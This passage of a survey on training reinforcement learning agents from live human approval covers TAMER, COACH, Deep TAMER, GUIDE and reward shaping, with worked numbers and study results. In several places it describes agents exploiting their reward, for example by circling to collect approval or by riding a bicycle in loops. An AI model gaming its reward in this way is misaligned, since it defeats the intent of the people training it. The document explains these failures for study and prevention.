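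An agent that misinterprets a teacher's silence can do worse than one that ignores it. In a grid world with a scripted reward-focused teacher, an agent that assumed the right strategy identified the goal behavior in 65 steps on average. An agent that assumed a balanced teacher needed 153 steps, and one that assumed a punishment-focused teacher failed in most runs because it treated silence after its errors as approval. I-SABL, an algorithm that estimates the teacher's strategy during training, needed 69 steps. With human volunteers, I-SABL learned the complete behavior in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that assumed a balanced teacher. Many of these volunteers knew dog training, so the advantage would probably be smaller with teachers like the paid workers.

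The model also assumes that a teacher's habits stay fixed. They did in about 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study, but in 7% the teacher moved from reward-focused to balanced feedback. One participant ignored errors throughout and, as the dog improved, began to reward correct actions only at random. Silence meant "wrong" at the start of that session, but later it could also follow a correct action.

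A designer could tell teachers how the agent will interpret silence. Cederborg and colleagues tried this with 26 people who judged the actions in recorded Pac-Man games. Before receiving any such instruction, they stayed silent on 30% of the actions. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as a sign that it could have done better. Both groups judged mirrored versions of the same videos, and the researchers used the judgements to guide agents through 1,000 games of learning.

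| Source of judgements | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant approval removed much of the benefit of having a teacher. The instruction also asked them to press the "good" key only when sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action, so the loss may come from this stricter standard as much as from the meaning given to silence. The opposite instruction did almost no harm. It asked people to keep approving of reasonable play, which suits those who already like to approve.

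### Demonstrating to a learner in view

Demonstrators also adapt if they can see what the agent has learned. Zang, Tian and colleagues, in *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration* (2010), had 20 people teach a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost and nine dots. Half played 30 games without seeing the agent play, and the agent then practised alone for 60 games. The other half played 15 games, after which the agent practised out of sight for 30. These teachers then watched its last 45 games and could pause, rewind to a mistake and play on from there, up to 15 times.

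The teachers who watched gave fewer demonstrations, 24 on average, but their agents played better by the end. All ten could estimate how well their agent played, while half of the others could not. Seven of the ten said they had changed how they played. The recordings confirmed this, since early and late demonstrations differed more among people who reported a change than among people who didn't. Teachers whose agents started out badly changed the most.

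Zang and colleagues conclude that teachers gave better demonstrations because they understood the learner better, but the study's design doesn't isolate that cause. Rewinding to a mistake also provides examples of recovery, which ordinary demonstrations lack. A teacher who didn't understand the agent at all could get some of the benefit just by starting each demonstration where the agent had failed.

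Watching also kept people interested. All ten who watched felt that they had made a difference, compared with five of those who taught without watching. Four of the ten said they would continue until the agent played well enough, and one until it stopped improving, while everyone in the other group answered in minutes or games. People may therefore do more teaching when an agent shows steady progress, but they may see no reason to perfect it once it plays acceptably.

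### Teaching as a sequence of decisions

Hilpert and colleagues, who showed people recordings of learning robots, looked at the decisions behind the feedback. From 204 written answers they built the TOSS framework, named after its four parts:

- A trigger is the behavior that prompts the teacher to act. The teacher judges whether it is a pattern or a one-off, whether it is wanted, and how it compares with the task's demands or with the robot's own progress.
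- An objective is what the teacher wants to change: how the robot moves, what it achieves or what it knows.
- A signal is the means, which may be feedback, corrective advice, a demonstration, information or deliberately doing nothing.
- A strategy is the overall plan, such as coaching the robot, redesigning it, changing the task or leaving it to explore.

A robot arm sometimes swung too far sideways, so one participant wanted to encourage shorter, more precise movements. Here the trigger was an occasional failure, the objective was precision, the signal was corrective advice and the strategy was coaching. Teachers can also skip some of these parts. For example, someone who gives a robot an extra sensor may be acting without a trigger, to prevent a failure that has not happened yet.

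The TOSS framework suggests why the same behavior can draw opposite responses. When a clumsy push finally touches the target, a teacher who remembers the robot's earlier attempts sees progress, while one who looks only at the task sees failure. The first teacher's feedback depends on the agent's current policy, so a fixed reward function cannot express it. TOSS also adds meanings of silence that Loftin and colleagues' model leaves out. A teacher may stay silent to test whether the robot can manage alone, because the robot has mastered the task, or because the teacher has run out of ideas.

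Participants described these plans but did not carry them out, and Sophie's teachers dropped plans that had no visible effect. Because the question was how they would help the robot learn better, participants could also propose things that no live experiment would have allowed. Some wanted to give the robot a map or move vases out of its way, which they could not have done with only a reward slider.

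## Training an agent from live approval and disapproval

When a teacher presses "good", the agent receives a number, usually 1, and the learning algorithm's designer has to decide what that number means. Suppose an agent in a maze usually takes a long detour to the exit. This time it takes a shorter route, though not the shortest, and the teacher presses "good".

The algorithm can treat the press as a label, meaning that the turn is correct at this spot and the agent should repeat it. It can treat the press as a reward, like a point in the game, so that the agent looks for the behavior that collects the most presses in the long run. Or it can treat the press as a comparison, meaning that the turn was better than what the agent usually does at this spot. In that case, the same turn may deserve a "bad" later, once the agent usually takes the shortest passage.

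Sophie and Cobot treated feedback as reward. Of the later algorithms, TAMER treats it as a label and COACH treats it as a comparison. The same key presses can produce very different agents depending on which interpretation is used.

### TAMER: feedback as a label

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) assumes that a teacher already considers an action's long-term effects when judging it. The agent therefore doesn't need to add up future feedback and can choose the action it expects the teacher to approve of most. It predicts the teacher's feedback for taking action a in state s with a learned reward model, Ĥ(s, a), and ignores the environment reward.

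In the general version that Knox and Stone published a year later, the agent repeats these steps for as long as it runs:

1. Collect h, the teacher's feedback since the previous step.
2. If h is zero, go straight to step 4.
3. Subtract the model's prediction for the previous state and action from h, and adjust the model by a fraction of this error.
4. Observe the new state.
5. Predict the feedback for every available action, and take the action with the highest prediction.
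6. Store the features of this state and action, and wait for the next step.

If the model keeps one number for each state and action, the adjustment is

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

where α is the step size. With a prediction of 0.2, feedback of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the error is 0.8 and the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. It would take 20 approvals in a row to push the estimate above 0.9. But the agent doesn't need accurate estimates, only the right order, because it just picks the highest.

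The teacher's feedback also makes the agent explore. Suppose the agent values its best action at 0.28 and the next best at 0.19. One disapproval lowers the first to 0.152, so the agent tries the second next time. If the first action had reached 0.9, the teacher would have needed to disapprove five times in a row. Knox and Stone found that this was enough exploration for their tasks, without any random moves. It works less well if the teacher doesn't know about a good action, since the agent may never try it.

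The agent skips the update when the teacher is silent because the teacher may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied. It uses a constant step size to give recent feedback more weight than old feedback, because Knox and Stone expected teachers to raise their standards as the agent improves.

A table with one number per state and action is infeasible in Tetris because the board has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible configurations. Knox and Stone instead described each placement of a piece by how it changes features such as the column heights and the number of holes. The predicted feedback is a weighted sum of these changes, and each update adjusts the weights. Disapproval of one placement that leaves a hole therefore lowers the prediction for other placements that leave holes.

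In Tetris, teachers had more than a second to judge each action. In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it had taken several more actions before anyone could press a key. Knox and Stone therefore gave each recent action a share of the credit for the feedback, equal to the probability that the teacher was responding to that action. They assumed the teacher's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

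Suppose the teacher presses "good" just as a step ends. That step began only 0.15 seconds ago, so it gets no credit. The step before it began 0.3 seconds ago and overlaps 0.1 of the window's 0.4 seconds, so its credit is 0.25. The two steps before that get 0.375 each. If these three credited steps have separate estimates of 0.2, the error is again 0.8, and the estimates rise by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03. The total is 0.08, as in the earlier example, but part of it goes to moves the teacher did not mean.

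### What TAMER's agents achieved

Knox and Stone had nine people teach Tetris agents with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. The trainers knew nothing about the agents' features or algorithm, and four had no background in computer science. By the third game, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for automatic learners.

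| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The taught agents did far better in the first few games, but the best automatic learner eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. The count of three games excludes two earlier runs on which the teachers had practised.

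The teachers may not have been what limited TAMER's performance. Most stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought the agent could not improve any further. But Knox and Stone suspected that the constant step size was the problem, and pointed out that Q-learning and a similar method, Sarsa, also do badly at Tetris with a constant step size. They also suggested that a weighted sum of the features may be good enough to choose placements well but not to predict feedback.

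In Mountain Car, 19 people taught agents for 20 episodes at a time. These agents were compared with two Sarsa agents, one tuned to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the taught agents beat the Sarsa agent tuned for 3 episodes throughout, and beat the one tuned for 20 for the first five episodes, after which it caught up. Agents with the five best teachers stayed ahead of both Sarsa agents, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the one tuned for 20 episodes. The four teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

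Knox and Stone concluded that agents taught by people perform better early in training but well-tuned automatic learners reach a higher peak, so they later combined human feedback with the reward signal that automatic learners use.

### Why adding up approval produces loops

A TAMER agent chooses actions to maximize only the next piece of feedback. Planning ahead to maximize total feedback, as an agent would with points, causes problems because teachers give more approval than disapproval.

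Suppose the feedback averages 0.5 per step whatever the agent does, and the discount factor is 0.95. Walking in circles forever is worth

0.5 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.95) = 10

An agent that walks to the exit in four steps ends the episode and collects only

0.5 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 + 0.8574) ≈ 1.85

So the agent does better by never finishing. To make the exit equally attractive, the teacher would have to give 10 for the last step, twenty times the usual amount. In general, the feedback for the last step must be r / (1 − γ), where r is the average feedback and γ is the discount factor. That is about 1.7 for a discount factor of 0.7 and 50 for a factor of 0.99. With a factor of zero, as in TAMER, it is just 0.5, so the exit needs no bonus. A TAMER agent can still walk in circles if the teacher approves of every move, but it has nothing to gain by avoiding the exit, and a few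 disapprovals will stop the circling.

Knox and Stone called this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they looked for it in feedback from real teachers. They trained agents for 4,000 episodes to maximize the feedback predicted by the reward models of the 19 Mountain Car teachers, using discount factors from 0 to 1. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at a discount factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99, with the agents collecting more predicted approval as they got worse at the task.

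Those teachers had trained agents that weighed only immediate feedback, and they might have taught differently if the agents had also weighed future feedback. So Knox and Stone had 42 people each train an agent live in a grid world of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Each agent used one of five discount factors. The agent recalculated the value of every cell after each change in the reward model, about 40 times per move, so poor planning could not explain a failure.

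Agents with higher discount factors reached the goal less often. At the end of training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained a loop with a positive total reward. Teachers adapted, and most of those whose agents had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more disapproval than approval. One teacher whose agent had a factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. However, half of the teachers who mostly disapproved still left a positive loop in the model.

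If a designer allowed only negative feedback, the agent would learn to end the episode in any way possible, including by failing. Knox and Stone preferred to remove the ending. When the agent reached the goal, it went back to the start, and feedback after that point still counted towards the moves before it. In the example above, finishing is then worth 10, the same as circling, so any extra approval for reaching the exit makes finishing the better choice.

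With 107 new teachers, agents did about equally well in this version with each of the four discount factors below 1. Knox and Stone then blocked the usual route just before the goal and tested the agents that had learned it. Another route was found by 9 of the 19 most far-sighted agents, which had a factor of 0.99, by 1 of 14 with a factor of 0.9, and by none with lower factors. A TAMER agent learns which moves the teacher likes but not what they are meant to achieve, so it has no goal to work towards when those moves stop working.

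The fix has not been shown to work in large games, though, where an agent can't recalculate every state and mostly updates those near its current position. Knox and Stone tried such an agent in the same grid world. It needed a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for the agent that updated every state. They suspect that approval makes familiar cells look better than distant ones, whose values are still zero, so the agent stays where it has already been.

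### What people mean by "good"

Positive loops could be a mistake that teachers would avoid if they thought about it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, using virtual dogs that had to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. They showed 39 people 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, and asked for feedback on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (1).

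One possible loop follows the path most of the way, cuts back through the garden and returns to the start. Ho and colleagues added up each person's feedback for the loop's six steps. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the average was 1.20. Only one person gave feedback that suited a dog trying to collect treats.

Perhaps the others thought that the dog would hate the scoldings more than it enjoyed the praise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a longer analysis of the experiment. They had asked the participants which sequences a dog would like, such as whether it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 participants still produced at least one loop that the dog would enjoy. The result was nearly the same for 80 new participants,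 whether the scale offered only physical treatment such as shocks and biscuits (36 of 40) or only words (35 of 40). Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to tell the learner what is right, not to give it an incentive.

This counts against treating feedback as reward, but it doesn't fully support treating it as a label. In the 2015 analysis, 17 of the 39 people approved of almost any step that stayed on the path, including steps away from the house. An agent that treated this approval as a label would learn to keep off the flowers but not which way to walk. Since every move came from a different dog, these people may have been teaching the general rule first and never had the chance to teach anything more specific.

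In a second experiment, 37 people taught one dog for eight days. The researchers scripted the dog to improve, and on the last day it walked the loop. This time 24 of the 37 gave the loop a positive total, and the average fell to 0.67. People also gave less positive feedback for correct steps as the dog improved. Neither a fixed label nor a fixed reward can represent this, because the feedback changed while the moves stayed the same.

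### COACH: feedback as a comparison

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people give the same move different feedback depending on what the agent did before. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a long route around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant saw one of these behaviors for two episodes, then saw the dog take the long route in the third.

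The first step of that route received an average score, on a scale from −50 to 50, of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. An algorithm that requires a constant label for this step would get contradictory data from the three groups.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

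A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the action's value under the current policy, and V(s) is the average value of the actions the policy would choose in that state. The advantage is positive if the action is better than usual. Say the route through the green is worth 2 points, the long route 5 and the shortest route 6. The long route then has an advantage of 3 for a dog that always walks through the green and −1 for a dog that always takes the shortest route. As a good action becomes the agent's usual behavior, its advantage shrinks to zero, much as people's praise does.

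The experiment doesn't fit this perfectly. For a dog that always takes the long route, the advantage of taking it again is zero, yet these dogs got the most negative feedback. Their teachers may have been reacting to having their advice ignored for two episodes.

The advantage is convenient because a standard way of improving a policy already uses it. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities, and let ρ be the expected discounted reward. A known result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which to change θ so that ρ rises:

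∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

where d(s) is the discounted frequency with which the agent visits state s. The probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Subtracting V(s) from every Q(s, a) in that state therefore changes nothing, and A(s, a) can replace Q(s, a).

The agent can't compute this sum over all states and actions, but by playing it samples them. It meets state s in proportion to d(s) and takes action a with probability π(a | s), so dividing by π(a | s) corrects for the fact that common actions turn up more often. Each step then gives the update

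Δθ = α A(s, a) ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

COACH, which stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, puts the teacher's feedback f in place of A(s, a):

Δθ = α f ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

Suppose an agent goes right with probability 0.2 and left with probability 0.8, and computes these probabilities by applying softmax to one preference score per action. It goes right and the teacher approves, so f = 1. With α = 0.1, the score for right rises by 0.08 and the score for left falls by 0.08, which raises the probability of going right to about 0.227. If that probability had already been 0.99, the approval would hardly have changed it. If the teacher gives no feedback, f = 0 and the scores stay the same.

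If the teacher's feedback equals the advantage, this procedure reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. A teacher would have to see the agent's policy to give such feedback exactly, but in practice people can only estimate the policy from the agent's behavior. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can learn suboptimal behavior even from advantage feedback, as well as from ordinary rewards and from feedback on whether an action matches the target policy. They proved that a variant, episodic COACH, converges for all three.

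MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers taught it five behaviors, such as following a ball. With COACH, the robot learned each one in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviors but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons, such as going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, partly because it kept forgetting what it had learned.

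The forgetting follows from TAMER's update rule. Suppose several quick presses have added up to a strong signal and raised the estimate for staying near the ball to 3. The robot stays again, and the teacher presses "good" once. The error is 1 − 3 = −2, so with a step size of 0.1 the estimate falls to 2.8. If the estimate for driving forward is 2.9, the robot now drives forward, even though the teacher has just praised it for staying. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure repeatedly with the robot. In COACH, any approval makes the approved action more likely.

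The comparison involved a single teacher, who helped design COACH and deliberately praised the robot less as it improved. The comparison shows how TAMER can fail, but not how often it would fail with ordinary teachers. COACH works less well with people who approve of everything, because each approval strengthens whatever the agent did.

### Deep TAMER on Atari Bowling

TAMER's early agents received a short list of features that a researcher had chosen. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) instead used two successive 160-by-160-pixel images of the screen from the Atari game Bowling, and a neural network predicted the feedback from them.

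A network that processes images normally needs far more examples than a person can supply, so Warnell and colleagues reduced the feedback needed in two ways. First, before any teaching, they trained the image-processing part of the network on screens from random play to compress two images into 100 numbers and reconstruct them. The teacher's feedback then only had to train the much smaller part that turned those numbers into predictions. Second, the agent stored all its feedback and kept learning from it, updating the network every 10 steps while teachers responded about once every 25.

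Deep TAMER's update also differed slightly from TAMER's. Suppose two steps share the credit equally, with predictions of 1 and 0, and the teacher's feedback is 0.5. TAMER compares the feedback with the weighted average of the predictions, so the error is zero. Deep TAMER compares it with each prediction separately and moves both towards 0.5.

Nine people each played two games, practised teaching for ten minutes and then taught a new agent for 15 minutes. Six of the agents beat their teachers' scores and the other three matched them. The agents' average score passed the teachers' after seven minutes and a professional game tester's by the end. Two automatic learning methods learned nothing useful in 15 minutes, and according to Warnell and colleagues, such methods scored only 35 to 70 out of 270 even after days of training. The original TAMER, which used a weighted sum over the same images,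 also failed.

In 2017, Warnell and colleagues' result was evidence that people can teach an agent to play better than they do, as long as they can recognize a good throw. The result depends a lot on the choice of game, because they tested only Bowling, which was unusually hard for the automatic learners of the time. In 2024, an automatic learner did about as well as the taught agents in a modified version of Bowling.

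### GUIDE

That later comparison comes from Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, who went back to treating feedback as reward. The teacher hovers the mouse over a scale, and its position gives a value between −1 and 1 at every step. The agent adds this value to the environment reward:

rₜ = rₜ(teacher) + rₜ(environment)

The agent then learns from the sum with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues used DDPG with a discount factor of 0.99. In DDPG, one neural network outputs an action from a continuous range and another estimates that action's value.

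Meanwhile, another network, the reward model, learns to predict the teacher's feedback from the state and action. The teacher leaves after ten minutes, and the reward model supplies the feedback for another ten. To keep the model from memorizing the session, the researchers set aside one episode in five and stopped training the model when its predictions for those episodes no longer improved.

The agents learned three tasks from images:

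- In Bowling, the agent chose where to release the ball, when to start steering it and in which direction, and earned a point for each pin.
- In Find Treasure, it searched a maze of which it could see only the parts it had explored.
- In one-on-one hide-and-seek, it chased a scripted hider that moved away when the agent came near.

Both maze tasks gave 10 points for success and took away 1 point per step, and an episode lasted at most 15 seconds. This scoring happens to keep the agent from earning a net reward by going around in circles, because the teacher can add at most 1 point per step, which only cancels the penalty. In a game without a step penalty, an agent trained with GUIDE could earn reward this way.

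Fifty people with no knowledge of the tasks or algorithms each received $20 to teach the agents. Zhang and colleagues compared the results with those of DDPG alone, a related automatic learner (SAC), and a version of Deep TAMER updated to handle continuous actions.

In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well, though each test was a single game of ten throws. In the mazes, where each test covered 100 episodes, GUIDE had a success rate up to 30% higher than that of DDPG alone and reached the automatic learners' level in half the time. Averaged over the fifty teachers, GUIDE beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. More teachers also got their agent to any given level of success with GUIDE than with Deep TAMER.

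Part of the benefit seems to come from exploration. After two minutes of teaching, agents in Find Treasure uncovered the maze faster than agents trained by DDPG alone, but by the end of training both groups explored at about the same rate.

GUIDE and Deep TAMER differ in several ways, any of which could explain the gap in their results. GUIDE's teachers gave feedback by hovering over a scale, while Deep TAMER's chose between discrete responses. GUIDE also planned ahead and used the environment reward, which Deep TAMER ignores. The evidence for GUIDE's reward model is weaker, since Zhang and colleagues mainly illustrate its predictions on new episodes. A comparison with an agent that continued training on only the environment reward after the teacher left would have shown how much the model adds. A successor, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), uses preferences to change how this model learns.

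Zhang and colleagues also trained maze agents with a reward function they coded themselves, which gave points for exploring and then for getting closer to the target. They treat it as an upper bound on what a teacher could achieve. Where a designer can write such a function, there is little reason to hire fifty people to give feedback.

Before training an agent, each participant took six short tests. They lined up a ball with a target by eye, clicked when a screen changed color, predicted where a moving ball would go, picked out a shape that could not be rotated to match another, found a piece that fitted a given one, and recognized a maze from a video of someone moving through it. People who ranked higher on these tests trained better agents (p = 0.001), and the top 15 scorers came closer to the upper bound than the group as a whole. The rotation and fitting tests were the best predictors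 overall. In hide-and-seek, reflexes mattered too, probably because the game moves fast and late feedback is credited to the wrong move.

Six tests and three tasks give 18 correlations, so one of them could easily look significant by chance. The overall relationship is more convincing, and it suggests that someone comparing two training methods should give both to the same people, or at least to groups with similar test scores, because a few quick teachers in one group could be enough to produce a difference.

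### Allowing for the teacher's delay

All of these systems depend on an estimate of how long the teacher takes to respond.

| System | Task | Assumed delay | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Mountain Car | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds | Credit spread evenly |
| COACH | Wheeled robot | 0.2 seconds | Fixed shift, with fading credit for older steps |
| Deep TAMER | Bowling | about 0.2 to 4 seconds | Credit spread evenly |
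| GUIDE | Bowling | 2 seconds | Fixed shift |
| GUIDE | Find Treasure, hide-and-seek | 1 second | Fixed shift |

Reaction time alone can't explain a range from 0.2 to 4 seconds. In Bowling, Deep TAMER's teachers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues compared the even spread with a distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, which peaks at about 0.3 seconds, and found that agents learned better with the even spread. The even spread gives about half of the credit to actions more than two seconds old, while Knox and Stone's distribution gives them less than 1%.

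A wide window includes the throw, but it also credits everything else in those four seconds. A fixed shift is more precise if the teacher's delay is constant. Zhang and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for hovering, because the teacher gives a continuous signal and doesn't have to decide when to press. They chose the shifts of one and two seconds by trying the tasks themselves, and used the same values for all fifty participants. This would have matched slower teachers' feedback to the wrong moments, which may be one reason reflexes mattered.

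COACH combines a shift with an eligibility trace, a running record of recent updates in which older steps fade. For ordinary feedback, a step's weight fell by 5% with each new step, so it halved in just under half a second. The teacher could also give a stronger "good", worth 4, for which the weight fell by only 0.01% per step. It then took almost four minutes to halve, longer than it took to teach any of the behaviors, so one press rewarded the whole sequence that led up to it.

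Designers have to find the right delay again for each game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a neural-network version of COACH that worked with a delay of just over a second, about five times the original value. A designer can get a first estimate in a practice session by making the agent commit an obvious error at known times and measuring how long the teacher takes to respond. The consequences of this error should take as long to appear as those of errors in real play.

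## Combining teaching with the game's own score

A chess program that learns from wins and losses gets no reward until the game ends, so it plays dozens of moves without any sign of which ones were good. A teacher can judge each move within seconds but will misjudge some. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes the environment reward as flawless, because it defines success, but poor in information, and human feedback as rich in information but flawed. An agent that used both could learn quickly from the teacher at first and later use the reward to correct the teacher's mistakes. GUIDE adds the human feedback to the environment reward, but some other ways of combining them tolerate a teacher's mistakes much better.

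### Where teaching can enter the learner

Najar and Chetouani sort the ways of combining teaching with the game's score by the stage of learning that the teaching changes. Suppose an agent at a junction would earn 5 points in the long run by going left and 4 by going right. The teacher mistakenly prefers right, so a reward model trained on the teacher's feedback predicts −1 for left and 1 for right. The designer multiplies these predictions by a weight β, which starts at 1.

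If the designer adds the feedback to the reward, the agent learns a value of 4 for left and 5 for right, and goes right. Later updates carry the error back to the states that lead to the junction. If the agent can return to the junction, it can also collect the approval again.

Adding the feedback to the value estimates leads to the same wrong turn. The error also spreads if the algorithm uses the altered estimates in its updates.

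The designer can instead add the feedback only when the agent chooses an action. The agent still goes right at first, but it keeps estimating values from the game's own points. Once β falls below 0.5, it goes left, provided it has occasionally tried left and learned how many points that gives. If β shrinks by 2% per episode, this takes 35 episodes. An agent that received the mistaken feedback as reward would also have to unlearn the values it had learned from it.

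Finally, the teacher can guide the agent's exploration and nothing else, as Sophie's players did when they clicked on an object to suggest what to use next. A wrong suggestion wastes a trial, but the agent can then learn from the game's reward that the action was a bad one. The greater risk is that the agent may never try a good action because the teacher never suggests it.

### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

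Adding extra reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong even when a designer writes the reward carefully. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) recall an agent that was meant to ride a bicycle to a goal but rode in a loop, collecting the extra reward on each lap. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a soccer robot that earns so much reward for getting the ball that scoring hardly matters.

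Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward and described a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. From a starting state s₀, the discounted extra rewards add up to

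[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, as is every later term, so only −Φ(s₀) remains if the potential is zero where the episode ends. This amount doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so the extra reward changes the value of every action in s₀ equally and doesn't change which action is best.

The ten-step corridor from the first section shows the difference. The agent is in cell 5, the discount factor is 0.9, and the game gives one point at cell 10. A teacher gives 1 for every step forward and nothing for a step back. The agent paces between cells 5 and 6 forever because that is worth about 5.3, while walking to the end is worth only 4.8 (4.1 from the teacher's approval and 0.7 from the discounted point).

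Now suppose the potential is minus the number of steps left. The step from cell 5 to cell 6 earns 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4, and the step back earns 0.9 × (−5) + 4 = −0.5. After discounting, these rewards total 5 whether the agent paces between the two cells forever or walks straight to the end. Only walking to the end also earns the game's own point, so the agent does that.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as starting the value estimates at the potential. A misleading potential can therefore delay learning, as a bad first guess would, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

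Raw human feedback has no such guarantee because it can reward the agent for going in loops, as in the corridor, and it changes as the agent improves, whereas a potential is a fixed number for each state. Knox and Stone tried to turn feedback into a potential by giving each state the highest feedback that the reward model predicted for any action there, but this had little effect. They suspect that feedback mostly reflects which action is better in a given state, not which states are better, though their teachers may also have adapted to TAMER, which did not need comparisons between states.

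A method called dynamic potential-based advice tried to get around this by learning a potential from arbitrary advice during training. Each action in a state has its own potential, so the extra reward shifts the actions' values by different amounts, and the agent has to correct for this when it chooses. The method's inventors thought this correction was unnecessary if all the potentials started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found that bad advice could then permanently leave the agent with a worse policy, because the shift depends on the current potential, not the initial one. The original experiments had not tested for this. Adding the correction preserved the best policy, but good advice no longer sped up learning.

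Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which pushes the agent's early choices towards the advice without changing the reward, then gradually reduces the push to zero. In their experiments, good advice sped up learning and misleading advice did not prevent the agent from finding the best policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the episode as a reason to examine such claims carefully. Even a valid guarantee covers only the policy the agent finally learns, so an agent with a misleading adviser can still play badly while the push lasts.

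### Which combinations worked with TAMER

In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone tested eight ways of using a human teacher's reward model, Ĥ, in agents that also learned from the environment reward. They used two models that people had already trained in Mountain Car, one of typical quality and the best of 19. The agents learned for 500 episodes with the reinforcement learning algorithm Sarsa.

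| How Ĥ entered | Result compared with Sarsa alone |
|---|---|
| Added to the reward, with a fading weight | Better |
| Given to the learner as an extra input | Worse |
| Used to set the initial value estimates | Not consistently better |
| Added to the value estimates, with a constant weight | Better |
| Offered as an extra action, "do what Ĥ prefers" | Better with the best model, much worse with the typical one |
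| Added to the values only when choosing (action biasing) | Best overall |
| Allowed to choose the action with a fading probability (control sharing) | Second best |
| Turned into a potential | Little effect |

These results are for agents that started with low value estimates. Sarsa alone did better with high initial estimates, which make every untried action look attractive, but high estimates interfered with the teaching. In Mountain Car, the agent loses a point at every step, so an estimate that starts at 0 can only fall. Each time the agent followed the teacher, the estimate for that action fell, while the estimates for actions the teacher disliked stayed at 0. Starting all estimates at about −120, roughly what a good policy earns, removed the problem.

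With the typical teacher, several combinations beat both Sarsa and the teacher's model alone. Sarsa had not caught up with most of them even after 1,000 episodes, so the teaching did more than speed up learning.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) retested the four successful methods over a wide range of weights and added a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. Action biasing and control sharing again did best. Adding feedback to the reward made no significant difference in the new task, even with the most favorable weight. They concluded that "the more a technique directly affects action selection, the better it does", and that interfering with the value updates worsens performance. They tested only one learning algorithm on two small tasks, and one of the two researchers trained the model for the second task.

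### Policy shaping

Action biasing still converts a teacher's "good" into a number of points, and the designer has to guess how many. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) avoids this by treating each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best.

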